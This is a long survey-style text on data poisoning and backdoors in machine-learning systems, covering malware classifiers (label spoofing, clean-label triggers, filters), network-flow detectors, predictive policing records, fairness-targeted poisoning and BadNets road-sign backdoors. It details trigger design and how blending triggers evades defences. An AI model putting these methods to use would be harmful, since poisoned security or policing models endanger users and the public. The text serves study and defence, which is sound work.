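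ATLAS records this as a real incident, dates it to 2020 and lists the culprit as unknown. The entry has no references and identifies no classifier that trained on the files, so it is better evidence of an attempt to pollute the data than of a poisoned model. The uploader may not have meant to poison anything, since a researcher testing the mutation tool could have left the same traces. McAfee's researchers could recognise the flood because they had the files and their arrival times. A developer who received only a table of features and labels would have had much less evidence of it.

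### Provoking a false verdict

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can use false antivirus verdicts to damage a classifier. Their attack, label spoofing, works because antivirus engines and classifiers examine different parts of an app. The attacker hides a small piece of known malware in a harmless Android app, in a place where it doesn't run. Engines that search for known fragments flag the app, but the software that extracts features for the classifier ignores that part. The classifier therefore receives the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious".

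An attacker can flip labels this way without access to the labelling system. The antivirus engines correctly flag the fragment as malicious, but the label applies to the whole app, which still does nothing harmful.

In the journal version of their study, accepted in 2026, Lan and colleagues describe a live trial with 160 such apps. VirusTotal's engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 votes out of 62. The researchers also submitted 20,284 apps they had unpacked and repacked without adding malware, and no engine flagged any of them. This control shows that the hidden fragments caused the detections. Afterwards the researchers asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps, and it agreed.

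They simulated the next stage by changing labels in their own dataset of about 40,000 apps, to avoid polluting VirusTotal further. They tested three classifiers on the same features and adjusted each to catch 95 per cent of malware. The table gives the share of harmless apps that each classifier flagged as malware.

| Classifier | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
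| Linear classifier | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 12.0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Neural network | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 13.9% |

Lan and colleagues seem to overstate most of their results when they say that 1 per cent poison is enough for a denial of service, making the classifier too unreliable to use. The decision trees' false alarms rose only from six to seven per 1,000 harmless apps. The claim fits the neural network better under a stricter limit of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless apps. Under that limit, 328 poisoned apps among about 32,000 cut the network's detection rate by 10 per cent. A similar drop took five times as many poisoned apps for the linear classifier and ten times as many for the decision trees.

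The targeted version of the attack is more worrying because it needs so little poisoned data. The attacker makes near-copies of one harmless app and gets antivirus engines to flag them. The copies surround the original in the classifier's feature space, so the classifier learns to flag the original too. In some configurations, five copies (0.015 per cent of the training data) were enough. The attack closely resembles the scheme the former Kaspersky employees described, except that its target is a classifier instead of a rival's engine. Such a scheme is therefore technically feasible today, but this doesn't show that Kaspersky ever carried one out.

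Lan and colleagues also tried a defence that compares each app's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. They found that existing defences of this kind could reduce detection by more than is acceptable in a working product.

### Poison with correct labels

An attacker can poison a malware classifier even if every engine's verdicts are accurate. Severi and colleagues designed a backdoor attack in which all the poisoned files are harmless and correctly labelled. They assumed that the attacker could upload files to a scanning service but had no control over the engines that label them.

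In this attack, the trigger is a combination of values in a program's features, such as the number of sections in the file. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them. The antivirus engines don't flag them, and a security company trains its classifier on the files as examples of harmless software. The classifier then lets through malware that carries the same trigger.

It is hard to find a combination that outweighs all the other evidence that a program is malicious. The researchers used SHAP, a method that explains a classifier's prediction by dividing the credit among the features. Each feature gets a positive number if it pushed the prediction towards "malicious" and a negative one if it pushed it towards "harmless". The numbers add up to the classifier's raw score, which converts to a probability. For example, if the score starts from zero and three features contribute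 +2, +0.5 and −1.5, the total is 1, which corresponds to a 73 per cent probability of malware.

Adding up a feature's contributions over many programs shows how much the classifier relies on it, and whether it pushes verdicts toward harmless or malicious. Severi and colleagues used this information to design two kinds of trigger. The first combines influential features with values that are rare or that tell the classifier little, so a modest number of poisoned files can dominate what it learns about those values. The second uses a combination of values that already occurs in many harmless programs. Those programs weaken the trigger's influence on the classifier, but the poisoned files are harder to tell apart from them.

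They tested both on EMBER, which describes each program by 2,351 numbers and has 600,000 labelled training examples, half of them malicious. The first target was a classifier made of 100 decision trees. With a trigger of eight features and a poison rate of 1 per cent, or 6,000 files, the most effective attack hid more than 97 per cent of the malware that carried the trigger and that the clean classifier had recognised. Even at a poison rate of 0.25 per cent, more than half of this malware evaded detection. Accuracy on files without the trigger fell by less than 0.1 of a percentage point on average.

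Fooling a neural network took a larger trigger. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, a trigger of 32 features got about 95 per cent of malware past the network, and one of 128 features got about 99 per cent past it.

### What an attacker can change in a real file

These success rates assume that the attacker can choose any feature and give it any value found in harmless programs. An attacker who edits real files has much less freedom. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which scrambles properties of the file into a fixed set of counts, and editing a program to produce a chosen count is very hard. Severi and colleagues found 35 features that they could edit directly, and only 17 that they could change without disturbing others.

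With those 17 features and 1 per cent poison, the strongest attack on the decision trees succeeded on about 44 per cent of malware. Raising the poison rate to 2 per cent restored the attack to roughly its original strength. An attacker without access to the target model, who designed the trigger on a different one, got about 45 per cent of malware past the decision trees and 43 per cent past the neural network.

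The researchers also tried a much weaker attacker, who had to use a different model, knew only a fifth of the training data and chose a trigger that blended in. This attack reduced detection by about 11 percentage points when 1 per cent of EMBER's training set was poisoned, and by up to 40 points when 4 per cent (24,000 files) was.

The edited programs also have to work. Severi and colleagues tried to add triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing software. Some programs were too large for the chosen trigger. The harmless programs that could hold the trigger all kept their label, but only 61 to 66 per cent of the malware remained malicious. Attackers can discard the versions that break, so these failures are only a nuisance to them.

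The number of poisoned files may be a bigger obstacle. One per cent of EMBER is 6,000 files, but a company that trains on 100 million would need to take in a million poisoned ones if the required share stayed the same. Uploading that many might attract attention, as the ransomware mutants did from McAfee's researchers. It might also go unnoticed if the attacker spread the uploads over many months and accounts, because nobody has a reason to investigate a harmless file.

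The attack also worked on other file types. Severi and colleagues poisoned 1.5 per cent of the training data for a PDF classifier and got 79 per cent of malware containing the trigger past it, though results varied widely at lower poisoning rates. Poisoning 2 per cent of the training data for an Android app classifier let 57 per cent of such malware through.

### Filters that catch the stronger attack

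Severi and colleagues tried three ways of removing the poisoned files from EMBER before training. Two looked for groups of suspiciously similar files. They missed many of the poisoned files and discarded at least 45,000 harmless programs. The third, an isolation forest, looked for points that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows its effect on attacks that used the 17 editable features and 6,000 poisoned files.

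| Classifier | Trigger | Success before | Poison removed | Harmless files removed | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Rare values | 41% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 0.8% |
| Decision trees | Blends in | 17% | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |
| Neural network | Rare values | 59% | 6,000 | 14,512 | under 0.1% |
| Neural network | Blends in | 15% | 175 | 13,289 | 20% |

The isolation forest removed every poisoned file with rare values, along with a few per cent of the harmless files. It caught almost none of the files whose trigger blended in. Blending in made the trigger less effective, letting through only about one malicious program in six before filtering, but that rate is still useful to an attacker who can release thousands of variants.

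The good results also depend on the defenders' assumption that the attacker would use influential features. They therefore ran the filter on only the 32 most important. When they ran it on all 2,351, it found about 1 per cent of the poison.

### A trigger that protects one malware family

Yang and colleagues looked for traces of the backdoor in the finished classifier. They used a detector called MNTD, which trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and learns to tell the two groups apart. Given one clean classifier and one with the blended version of Severi and colleagues' backdoor, MNTD rated the backdoored one more suspicious about 92 per cent of the time. The test used a poison rate of 4 per cent, which may have made the backdoor easier to detect than at 1 per cent.

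Yang and colleagues suggested that the backdoor leaves a visible trace because it protects any malware that carries the trigger. A malware author has no interest in protecting competitors, so the researchers designed a backdoor, Jigsaw Puzzle, that activates only when a program has both the trigger and the traits that one author's programs already share. In the nested optimisation problem, the attacker looks for a trigger that makes the classifier classify that author's malware as harmless, while it still classifies other malware as malicious and harmless apps as harmless. The poisoned training files are again harmless apps with correct labels.

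The test used 149,534 Android apps and a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 100 apps in the training set. Yang and colleagues chose ten malware families of different sizes to protect from detection. The attack succeeded on 74 to 98 per cent of samples, depending on the family, and on more than 90 per cent in six of the ten. Performance on ordinary apps hardly changed.

The backdoor was less selective than its design suggests, because the trigger also protected some malware from other families, from 9 per cent in the best case to 66 per cent in the worst. Even so, MNTD and three other defences failed to detect the attack reliably. The triggers consisted of 17 to 47 features, while an average app has about 50. Yang and colleagues considered this unremarkable because some apps have around 200, but a defender who knew an app's earlier versions might notice the difference.

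In those experiments, the attacker also had the full training data and the same type of model as the target. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, the success rate stayed at 95 per cent for one family but fell to 75 per cent for a second and 49 per cent for a third. Yang and colleagues also built the trigger into real apps by inserting working code from harmless ones. The extra code changed other features too, which made the backdoor slightly easier to detect, but it still worked and got past MNTD.

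The main Android experiments leave out a harder test, which is whether the backdoor works on apps newer than the training data. Yang and colleagues divided their apps into training and test sets at random, rather than by date, to exclude the effects of changes in software. Lan and colleagues also tested on apps from the same eight months as their training data. A classifier in real use has to judge programs written after it was trained. By then the attacker's malware may have lost the traits on which Jigsaw Puzzle depends, or new training data may have diluted the poison. Retraining also gives the attacker another chance to add poison. A test on data split by date could show how long a backdoor lasts, and therefore how often the attacker would have to renew it.

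### Network traffic as training data

Intrusion detectors that learn from network traffic are vulnerable to the same kind of backdoor. The attacks on early network monitors gradually shifted what counted as normal, whereas *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) describes clean-label backdoors that activate only on a trigger. The study's classifiers use flow records, which summarise a connection by properties such as its length and the amount of data sent, without the content of individual packets.

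The trigger has to be a pattern in the flow records that the attacker can produce with real traffic. A connection can't carry many packets and no data, so changing one number in a record usually means changing others. The study reports effective attacks at low poison rates, but cautions that poisoning this kind of data is often remarkably difficult in practice. Once an operator has reduced the traffic to flow records and thrown away the packets, nobody can check what a suspicious connection carried.

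## Police records and crime forecasts, 2016 to 2026

A crime record is much harder to check than the label on a malware sample, because an analyst can run the malware again but the record is an officer's account of an event that is over. Forecasting models usually receive only a few fields of that account. Most research on corrupted police data covers records that were wrong or one-sided from the start, and only a few studies cover attackers who want to change a prediction.

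### What the forecasts learn from

Place-based systems forecast where crime will occur in a given period. Person-based systems, which EU law now restricts, forecast who will commit crimes or be victims of them. The best-known place-based product is PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used. According to its maker, it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

PredPol's model comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of crime in one area:

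rate = μ + Σ θ × ω × e^(−ω × age)

μ is the area's background rate, the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, and "age" is the time since each crime. The number θ is how many further crimes each crime triggers on average, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A crime recorded today then adds 0.02 to the expected number of crimes per day, and a week later it still adds 0.01. A false record adds as much as a true one, and it also slightly raises the estimate of μ for as long as it stays in the training data.

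Starting in 2012, Chicago police used some version of the Strategic Subject List, a person-based system, to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) report in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* that the score's inputs included a person's age at the latest arrest, earlier arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and the number of times the person had been shot or assaulted. An arrest is not a conviction, so a wrongful arrest could raise someone's score.

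The list covered 398,684 people when the data became public in 2017. More than a third of them had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, yet almost 70 per cent of that group had a high risk score. A RAND study of an early version found that the list did not reduce gun violence, but people on it were 50 per cent more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form that Chicago officers fill in after a street stop. If extra stops lead to extra arrests, and arrests raise the score, the list helps produce the data that justify it through a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data it is next trained on.

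### Biased, falsified and poisoned records

Richardson and colleagues use "dirty data" to mean records produced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. The term covers both an honest report of a discriminatory stop and a report based on planted evidence.

A biased record may be entirely true. If officers search drivers mostly in one district, the drugs they find there are real, but the records are poor evidence of drug use anywhere else. An official might falsify a record by inventing an offence, or by recording a serious assault as a minor one to improve the statistics. A poisoner also falsifies records, but does it to change what a model predicts. Officials who falsify crime figures are usually concerned with how they will look to their superiors or the newspapers, and may not know that a forecast depends on the same figures. A poisoner would know this and would choose the records that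 most affect the model.

Falsified records can raise or lower a crime forecast. Planted evidence adds crimes to an area's record, while downgrading offences removes them and may leave the area with too few patrols. The Los Angeles Police Department recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. This came to light only in 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues call the misclassification an error and found no evidence showing whether the wrong records reached the software.

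In New Orleans, a US Justice Department investigation found that officers had targeted transgender residents for arrest, sometimes fabricating evidence. People convicted under an old "crimes against nature" law made up about 40 per cent of the local sex offender register. If any of those convictions rested on fabricated evidence, they would still appear on the register as ordinary convictions.

Richardson and colleagues looked for places where officially documented police misconduct overlapped in time with a forecasting system, to find out how often such records might reach a forecast. They examined 13 US cities and counties. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the system, and the evidence on the other four was inconclusive. The study shows that bad data was available to these systems but does not show that it changed a forecast, and police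 departments and vendors published too little for anyone to check. None of the legal agreements that followed the investigations restricted the use of the old records.

A model may tolerate a fair number of falsified records. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of the researchers behind PredPol's model, removed between 2 and 20 per cent of the crimes from a real dataset, as if officers had downgraded them, and then added crimes in the same percentages. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), removing crimes shifted the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation only when the share was substantial, whereas adding them did so at 10 per cent.

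This result is reassuring about sloppy or scattered falsification across a whole city, but less so about someone falsifying records to target one neighbourhood, because the comparison covered the model's parameters, not its list of hot spots. A few dozen false records in a single square could move that square up the list while hardly affecting the parameters for the city.

### How a crime record loses its history

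Police departments share records, and the department that receives them may not know how they were produced. In 2013 a federal court found that the Maricopa County Sheriff's Office in Arizona had made unconstitutional and racially biased traffic stops. Records from those years are in AZ Link, a platform that lets police forces in the region share data. The police in Mesa, a city in the county, use AZ Link. In 2016 they signed a three-year contract with PredPol that required them to supply local crime data.

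Richardson and colleagues could not establish whether the data Mesa supplied included the sheriff's records. If so, a department that no court had criticised would have passed them on as its own crime data. Even if nobody meant to hide anything, the records would be laundered data in the broad sense, because PredPol could not have seen which ones came from the sheriff's office.

A police record loses more of its history when a department reduces it to the type, place and time of the crime for the software. Those details don't show whether a resident reported the crime or a patrol came across it, which officer wrote it up, or whether the case later collapsed. PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations to keep out data that depends on officers' discretion. Richardson and colleagues point out that officers also use discretion when they decide whether to record an incident as a crime.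 The researchers found no evidence that any vendor independently checked the police records it received.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol by police in Oakland, California, to look for drug crime. They used past police records and estimated actual drug use from public health surveys. The simulated patrols kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, mostly those of ethnic minorities, and the forecasts moved far from the estimated rates of drug use. Figures from Ensign and colleagues, who reused the data, show that the records were a poor guide to drug use. The area with the most records had 609 incidents and an area picked at random had 7, but estimated daily drug use was 3.69 incidents in the first and 2.36 in the second.

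Developers of such software objected that the simulation did not resemble their products, as Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) describe in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. PredPol did not use drug offences or arrests, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, relied on crimes that victims had reported. Patrols are also supposed to deter crime, and if they do, they may add few records of their own. In a trial in Pittsburgh, 20,000 patrols to predicted hot spots led to four arrests. The loop must be weak where patrols find so little, so the Oakland result applies mainly to offences that police discover themselves.

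Ensign and colleagues analysed the loop in its simplest form, with one officer and two districts. They modelled the crime records as an urn with one red ball for each recorded crime in district A and one black ball for each in district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other district that day go unrecorded.

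As an illustration, suppose that crime is equally common in both districts and that each starts with 10 records. The officer can expect to spend half the time in each. Now somebody adds five false records to district A, which gives it 15 of the 25 records, or 60 per cent. The next crime the officer finds will be in A with probability 0.6, and A will then have 16 records out of 26. Otherwise A will have 15 out of 26. On average, its share will be

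0.6 × 16/26 + 0.4 × 15/26 = 0.6

The same calculation applies to every later find, so A's expected share stays at 60 per cent. Every record after the first five false ones is true, but honest patrols never correct the forecast because the false records skew where they patrol.

A's share of patrols in any one city could still end up well above or below 60 per cent. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem that the long-run share follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends on the starting counts. With 10 records in each district, the curve centres on 50 per cent and has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The false records raise the average to 60 per cent, a shift about as large as luck often produces. They also raise the chance that A ends up with more than half the patrols from 50 to about 85 per cent, but officials who saw A reach 60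 per cent could not infer tampering from that figure.

Five false records among 25 is a very high poison rate of 20 per cent. If each district had started with 1,000 records, the same five would have raised A's expected share to only 50.1 per cent. A new system with little data is therefore much easier to mislead than one with years of records.

The outcome changes if crime is even slightly more common in one district. Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. In the long run B then gets all the patrols, no matter how many records each district started with. This is still a bad forecast, because B has only slightly more crime than A, but A's false records eventually stop mattering. That can take a very long time. If A starts with 15 records and B with 10, a rough calculation that ignores chance gives about 16,000 patrols, or 45 years at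 one patrol a day, before B has as many records as A.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that patrols find, in proportion to how often patrols visit each district. If district A gets 90 per cent of the patrols and district B gets 10 per cent, the department discards 90 per cent of the records of crimes found in A and 10 per cent of those in B. If crime is equally common in both, each district then gains records at 9 per cent of the crime rate (0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B).

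The correction was meant to counter feedback, but it also dilutes a single batch of poisoned records. In the illustration, the five false records would stay in the urn but would no longer affect which records are added next. After 1,000 further records, split evenly, A would have 515 out of 1,025, or 50.2 per cent.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the two Oakland areas with the most records. Based on estimated rates of drug use, 56.7 per cent of patrols should have gone to the first area. An urn model updated only with crimes the patrols found eventually sent all of them there, while the corrected model settled near the right share. They then filtered the data going into a copy of PredPol's model without changing the model itself. Before the filtering, its forecasts varied wildly from run to run; afterwards, they stayed around the right ratio but were still very noisy.

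A department can make this correction only if it knows where its patrols went and which records came from them. A file that lists only the type, place and time of each crime does not include that information. The correction also leaves residents' reports unchanged, because those do not depend on where the officer is, so someone who kept filing false reports could still distort the forecast. The method assumes that both the crimes patrols find and the crimes residents report follow the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise.

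### Crimes that nobody reports

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether forecasts based entirely on victims' reports avoid the problem, as the developers had suggested. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of the year and whether they had told the police. In the district of Usaquén, 18 per cent had been victims, and 13 per cent of those victims had reported it. In Kennedy, 13 per cent had been victims, and 28 per cent of those victims had reported it. That makes about 23 reports per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy, although crime was more common in Usaquén.

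The researchers simulated six years of crime in the city to match these rates and deleted the unreported crimes. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day it chose 50 squares, each a kilometre wide, as hot spots. On average, it picked only a fifth as many hot spots in Usaquén as the full data would have justified. In Kennedy it picked a quarter more than the full data justified. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims went to the police, needed 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy before it became a hot spot. A much simpler model, which averaged each square's recent crimes, made similar errors.

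Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because multiplying a whole district's figures by the same number can't show where in the district the unreported crimes took place. The city would need separate surveys for hundreds of small areas to find that out.

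This simulation had no false records and no attacker, but an official could produce the same distortion on purpose. Akpinar and colleagues note documented cases of police discouraging victims from filing complaints to keep serious crime figures down. Missing reports are harder to deal with than false ones because an unrecorded complaint leaves nothing in the dataset for a checker to question.

Bogotá's reporting rates are low, and the pattern there may not hold elsewhere. In a US national survey, reporting rates were 63 per cent for robbery and 25 per cent for rape and sexual assault. Reporting is also not always lowest in Black or poor neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, and the link between reporting and neighbourhood poverty was inconsistent.

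### Forecasts and older methods in Baltimore

Outsiders often struggle to find out which police forces use these systems. In 2021 Akpinar and colleagues described them as widespread in Europe, the UK and China. Police in Kent, in south-east England, had by then taken part in field trials of PredPol's model. New Orleans cancelled its contract with the data company Palantir in 2018, after a public outcry over a deal that key city officials had not known about. Semsar and colleagues date Baltimore's use of predictive models to around 2018. In 2019 Richardson and colleagues mentioned a PredPol login page for the city but no evidence of a finalised contract.

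Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's model with hot spots policing, the older practice of mapping where recent crimes cluster and sending officers there. Critics usually compare a forecast with perfect knowledge of crime, which no police force has. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore from January 2019, using real crime records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime there, and the next day's forecast used the crimes officers had detected. The researchers ran eight versions of the simulation, which differed in the number of officers, the kind of crime and whether residents also reported crimes.

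On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight versions. In five, it also had the smallest gap between police presence in Black and White neighbourhoods. Over the 300 days, though, its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods grew more unequal in all eight versions, compared with three for hot spots policing based on a year of records. PredPol's early advantage might therefore disappear in a longer run.

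The direction of the bias depended on which records the model received. PredPol's forecasts shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most versions when it used all recorded crime. The Oakland result is therefore a poor basis for predicting who will be over-policed in another city. Someone who chooses which categories of crime to feed into a model can redirect patrols without falsifying any records.

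Semsar and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the simulation. It treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and, where it includes residents' reports, gives every crime the same 40 per cent chance of being reported. It leaves out the differences between districts that mattered so much in Bogotá. It also assumes that patrols don't deter anyone.

### Attacks that make a risk score unfair

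None of these simulations includes an attacker who sets out to deceive the model. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an attack whose aim is to make a classifier treat two groups unequally. They measured inequality with a ratio:

D = share of the disadvantaged group with a favourable prediction / share of the advantaged group with one

A favourable prediction might be that someone has a low risk of committing another crime. D is the first group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the second group's, and US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 45 in the first and 50 in the second get favourable predictions. D is then 0.9. If an attack makes eight favourable predictions in the first group unfavourable and eight unfavourable predictions in the second group favourable,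 D falls to 37/58, or 0.64. The total number of favourable predictions is still 95, so a supervisor who watched only the total would see no change.

The method adapts the gradient search that Biggio and colleagues used against support vector machines. Each step changes the poisoned examples in the direction that most increases the difference between the groups in the trained model, rather than the model's overall error.

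Solans and colleagues tested a poisoning attack designed to make a model less fair, using records of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, that are often used in fairness research. The model had to predict whether a person would be rearrested within two years. Police activity influences who is rearrested, so even the clean labels are not a pure measure of reoffending. As the researchers added more poisoned data, the predictions became more unequal, while accuracy fell only modestly. The poisoned model more often gave unfavourable predictions to people in the disadvantaged group who deserved favourable ones, and favourable predictions to people in the advantaged group who deserved unfavourable ones. An ordinary poisoning attack, which aimed only to cause errors, had much less effect on fairness.

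An attacker who knew the model and its training data got steady results at every poison rate. An attacker who had to design the poison on a substitute model with similar data did well up to a poison rate of about 20 per cent. Above that, the results became erratic, and accuracy sometimes dropped so far that the developer would probably have noticed. Poison designed against logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple probability-based classifier. It had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

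These poison rates are high for criminal records. At a rate of one fifth, a training set of 3,000 people would contain 600 invented criminal histories. The attack required only that each value fall within the range seen in real records, so a court clerk might find some combinations absurd. Solans and colleagues mention an easier method, in which the tool's developer picks the training cases in a discriminatory way and doesn't need to invent anyone.

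### Poison that harms one small group

An attacker can seriously harm a small group without much changing the model's overall accuracy, which is the figure most people check. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population and the model's accuracy on it falls by 15 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.15 points.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* tests attacks that lower a model's accuracy on one chosen group, using several kinds of data but none from the police. The closest to police records is a set of nearly 49,000 US census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker had no access to the model or its training data, only to similar records. The attack copied records of people in the chosen group and gave the copies the wrong label. When it added two such copies for every member of the group, the model's accuracy on Black women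 who had finished high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent. Each group tested had between 10 and 100 members, so at that rate the attack added at most 200 false records.

The attack works because a flexible model can learn a separate rule for each cluster of similar people. The study includes a proof for an extreme case, in which the model's predictions for each group depend only on that group's data. With n records and k groups, an attacker then needs at most n/k false records for a better-than-even chance of changing the model. For 10,000 records and 100 groups, that is 100 false records. The limit holds because the smallest group can't have more than n/k records, and an equal number of contradictory ones is enough to put its label in doubt. Real models were more resistant, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even when false records outnumbered true ones by two to one.

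Defences gave uneven protection. In a test on face photographs, TRIM, a method from robust regression that discards the worst-fitting records, removed all the damage to one group and none of the damage to another. The study suggests that a carefully labelled set of test cases could expose such an attack, provided the people compiling it already know which groups to include.

Groups also differ in how many false records it takes to harm them. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how few false records would make a linear classifier misjudge at least half of a group. The best predictor was how much worse a model would fit the clean data if it misjudged that group. If the fit was nearly as good, a few false records were enough. This was also true of the census data, but Rose and colleagues had difficulty finding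 ordinary characteristics that reliably identified the vulnerable groups. A police force could not simply assume, for example, that its smallest districts were most at risk.

### Who could poison a working police system

Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate attack on a predictive policing model, and none of these experiments used a system that police were running at the time. The attacks on recidivism scores and census data targeted classifiers trained on labelled records of people, so they apply most directly to person-based systems. Place-based forecasts are simpler to attack, because adding records to a map square raises the forecast there without any optimisation.

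The attacker would need a way to add or remove records. Officers and records staff can do this directly, and a neighbouring department can do it through a shared database. Residents can file false reports, although an officer usually decides what to write down. Where the police patrol a fixed number of hot spots, as in the Bogotá simulation, every false hot spot also takes the place of a real one.

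A department could not detect the attack just from patrols finding no crime at a predicted hot spot, because the records would look the same if the hot spot were real and the patrols had scared offenders away. The department could tell false hot spots from real ones by leaving some predicted hot spots without extra patrols and comparing the results. How much crime such patrols prevent is uncertain. Akpinar and colleagues cite the Pittsburgh trial, which reported a 34 per cent drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots, and a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no statistical evidence of less crime in the targeted locations than in the control locations.

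## Road-sign classifiers with hidden triggers, 2017 to 2021

False labels on road signs ought to be easier to catch than false crime records if the developer looks at the photographs, because anyone can tell whether one shows a stop sign. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) covers customers who never see the training data because they pay somebody else to train a neural network or download a finished one.

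### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, each with a box drawn around the sign and a label of stop, speed limit or warning. Their network finds the parts of an image that might contain a sign, then classifies each part.

Gu and colleagues took the role of a dishonest supplier. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a trigger near the bottom of each sign and changed the copy's label to "speed limit". The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. They scaled it with the sign so that the network would learn it at different distances. They do not report what share of the training images they poisoned in this experiment, but in an earlier test on handwritten digits, the attack worked with a tenth of the training images poisoned.

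| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. A trigger that was only added digitally to training images can therefore work as a real object, though this test used one photograph of one sign.

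Later evidence on physical triggers is mixed. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that backdoors trained with a fixed trigger become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changes, as it would on a road. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports effective attacks with everyday objects as triggers, but it attacked face-recognition systems and used photographs of the real objects as the poisoned training images.

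### Why the test scores looked normal

The customer's test photographs do not show the trigger, so they never activate the backdoor, and adding more ordinary photographs would not reveal it. The network with the flower backdoor even scored slightly higher than the one without a backdoor.

The backdoors did reduce accuracy on speed limit signs. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points on those signs but by less than three overall. A customer who checked each kind of sign separately could have noticed the drop, but only by comparing the results with those of a network without a backdoor, which a customer who outsourced the training may not have.

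A sticker also hides part of the sign, which could cause mistakes without any backdoor. To check this, Gu and colleagues trained another network to give a random wrong answer whenever a sign had the yellow square. On signs with the square, the clean network was still right 82 per cent of the time and the backdoored one 1.3 per cent, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

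Developers often use transfer learning, or fine-tuning, to adapt an existing network to a new task instead of training one from scratch. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this process. They took a backdoored network trained on US signs, kept the layers that extract image features, and retrained the remaining three on clean photographs of Swedish signs.

On ordinary Swedish signs, the resulting network was right 74.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one adapted from a clean US network (72.7 per cent). With the trigger on the signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, while the other network's fell only to 70.2 per cent. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form that caused extra mistakes but didn't let the attacker choose which ones.

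The backdoor survived the retraining because some neurons in the last retained layer became active only when the trigger was present, and the retraining did not change that layer. We cannot tell from this result what would happen if the developer retrained every layer.

The researchers strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed those neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on signs with the trigger, about 25 points below the network without the backdoor, and to 68.3 per cent on signs without the trigger. The 25 per cent drop reported in the abstract comes from this strengthened version, which combines data poisoning with model poisoning.

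The Swedish developer downloads a file of parameters without the US photographs or their labels, so the download doesn't show where the data came from. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained networks, which hosted 39 of them. Many came with a hash, a short code computed from the file that lets a user check whether anyone has changed it, but 22 of the linked pages listed none. For one well-known network, the hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that its author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Even a correct hash shows only that the file is the one its author posted, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that the author planted.

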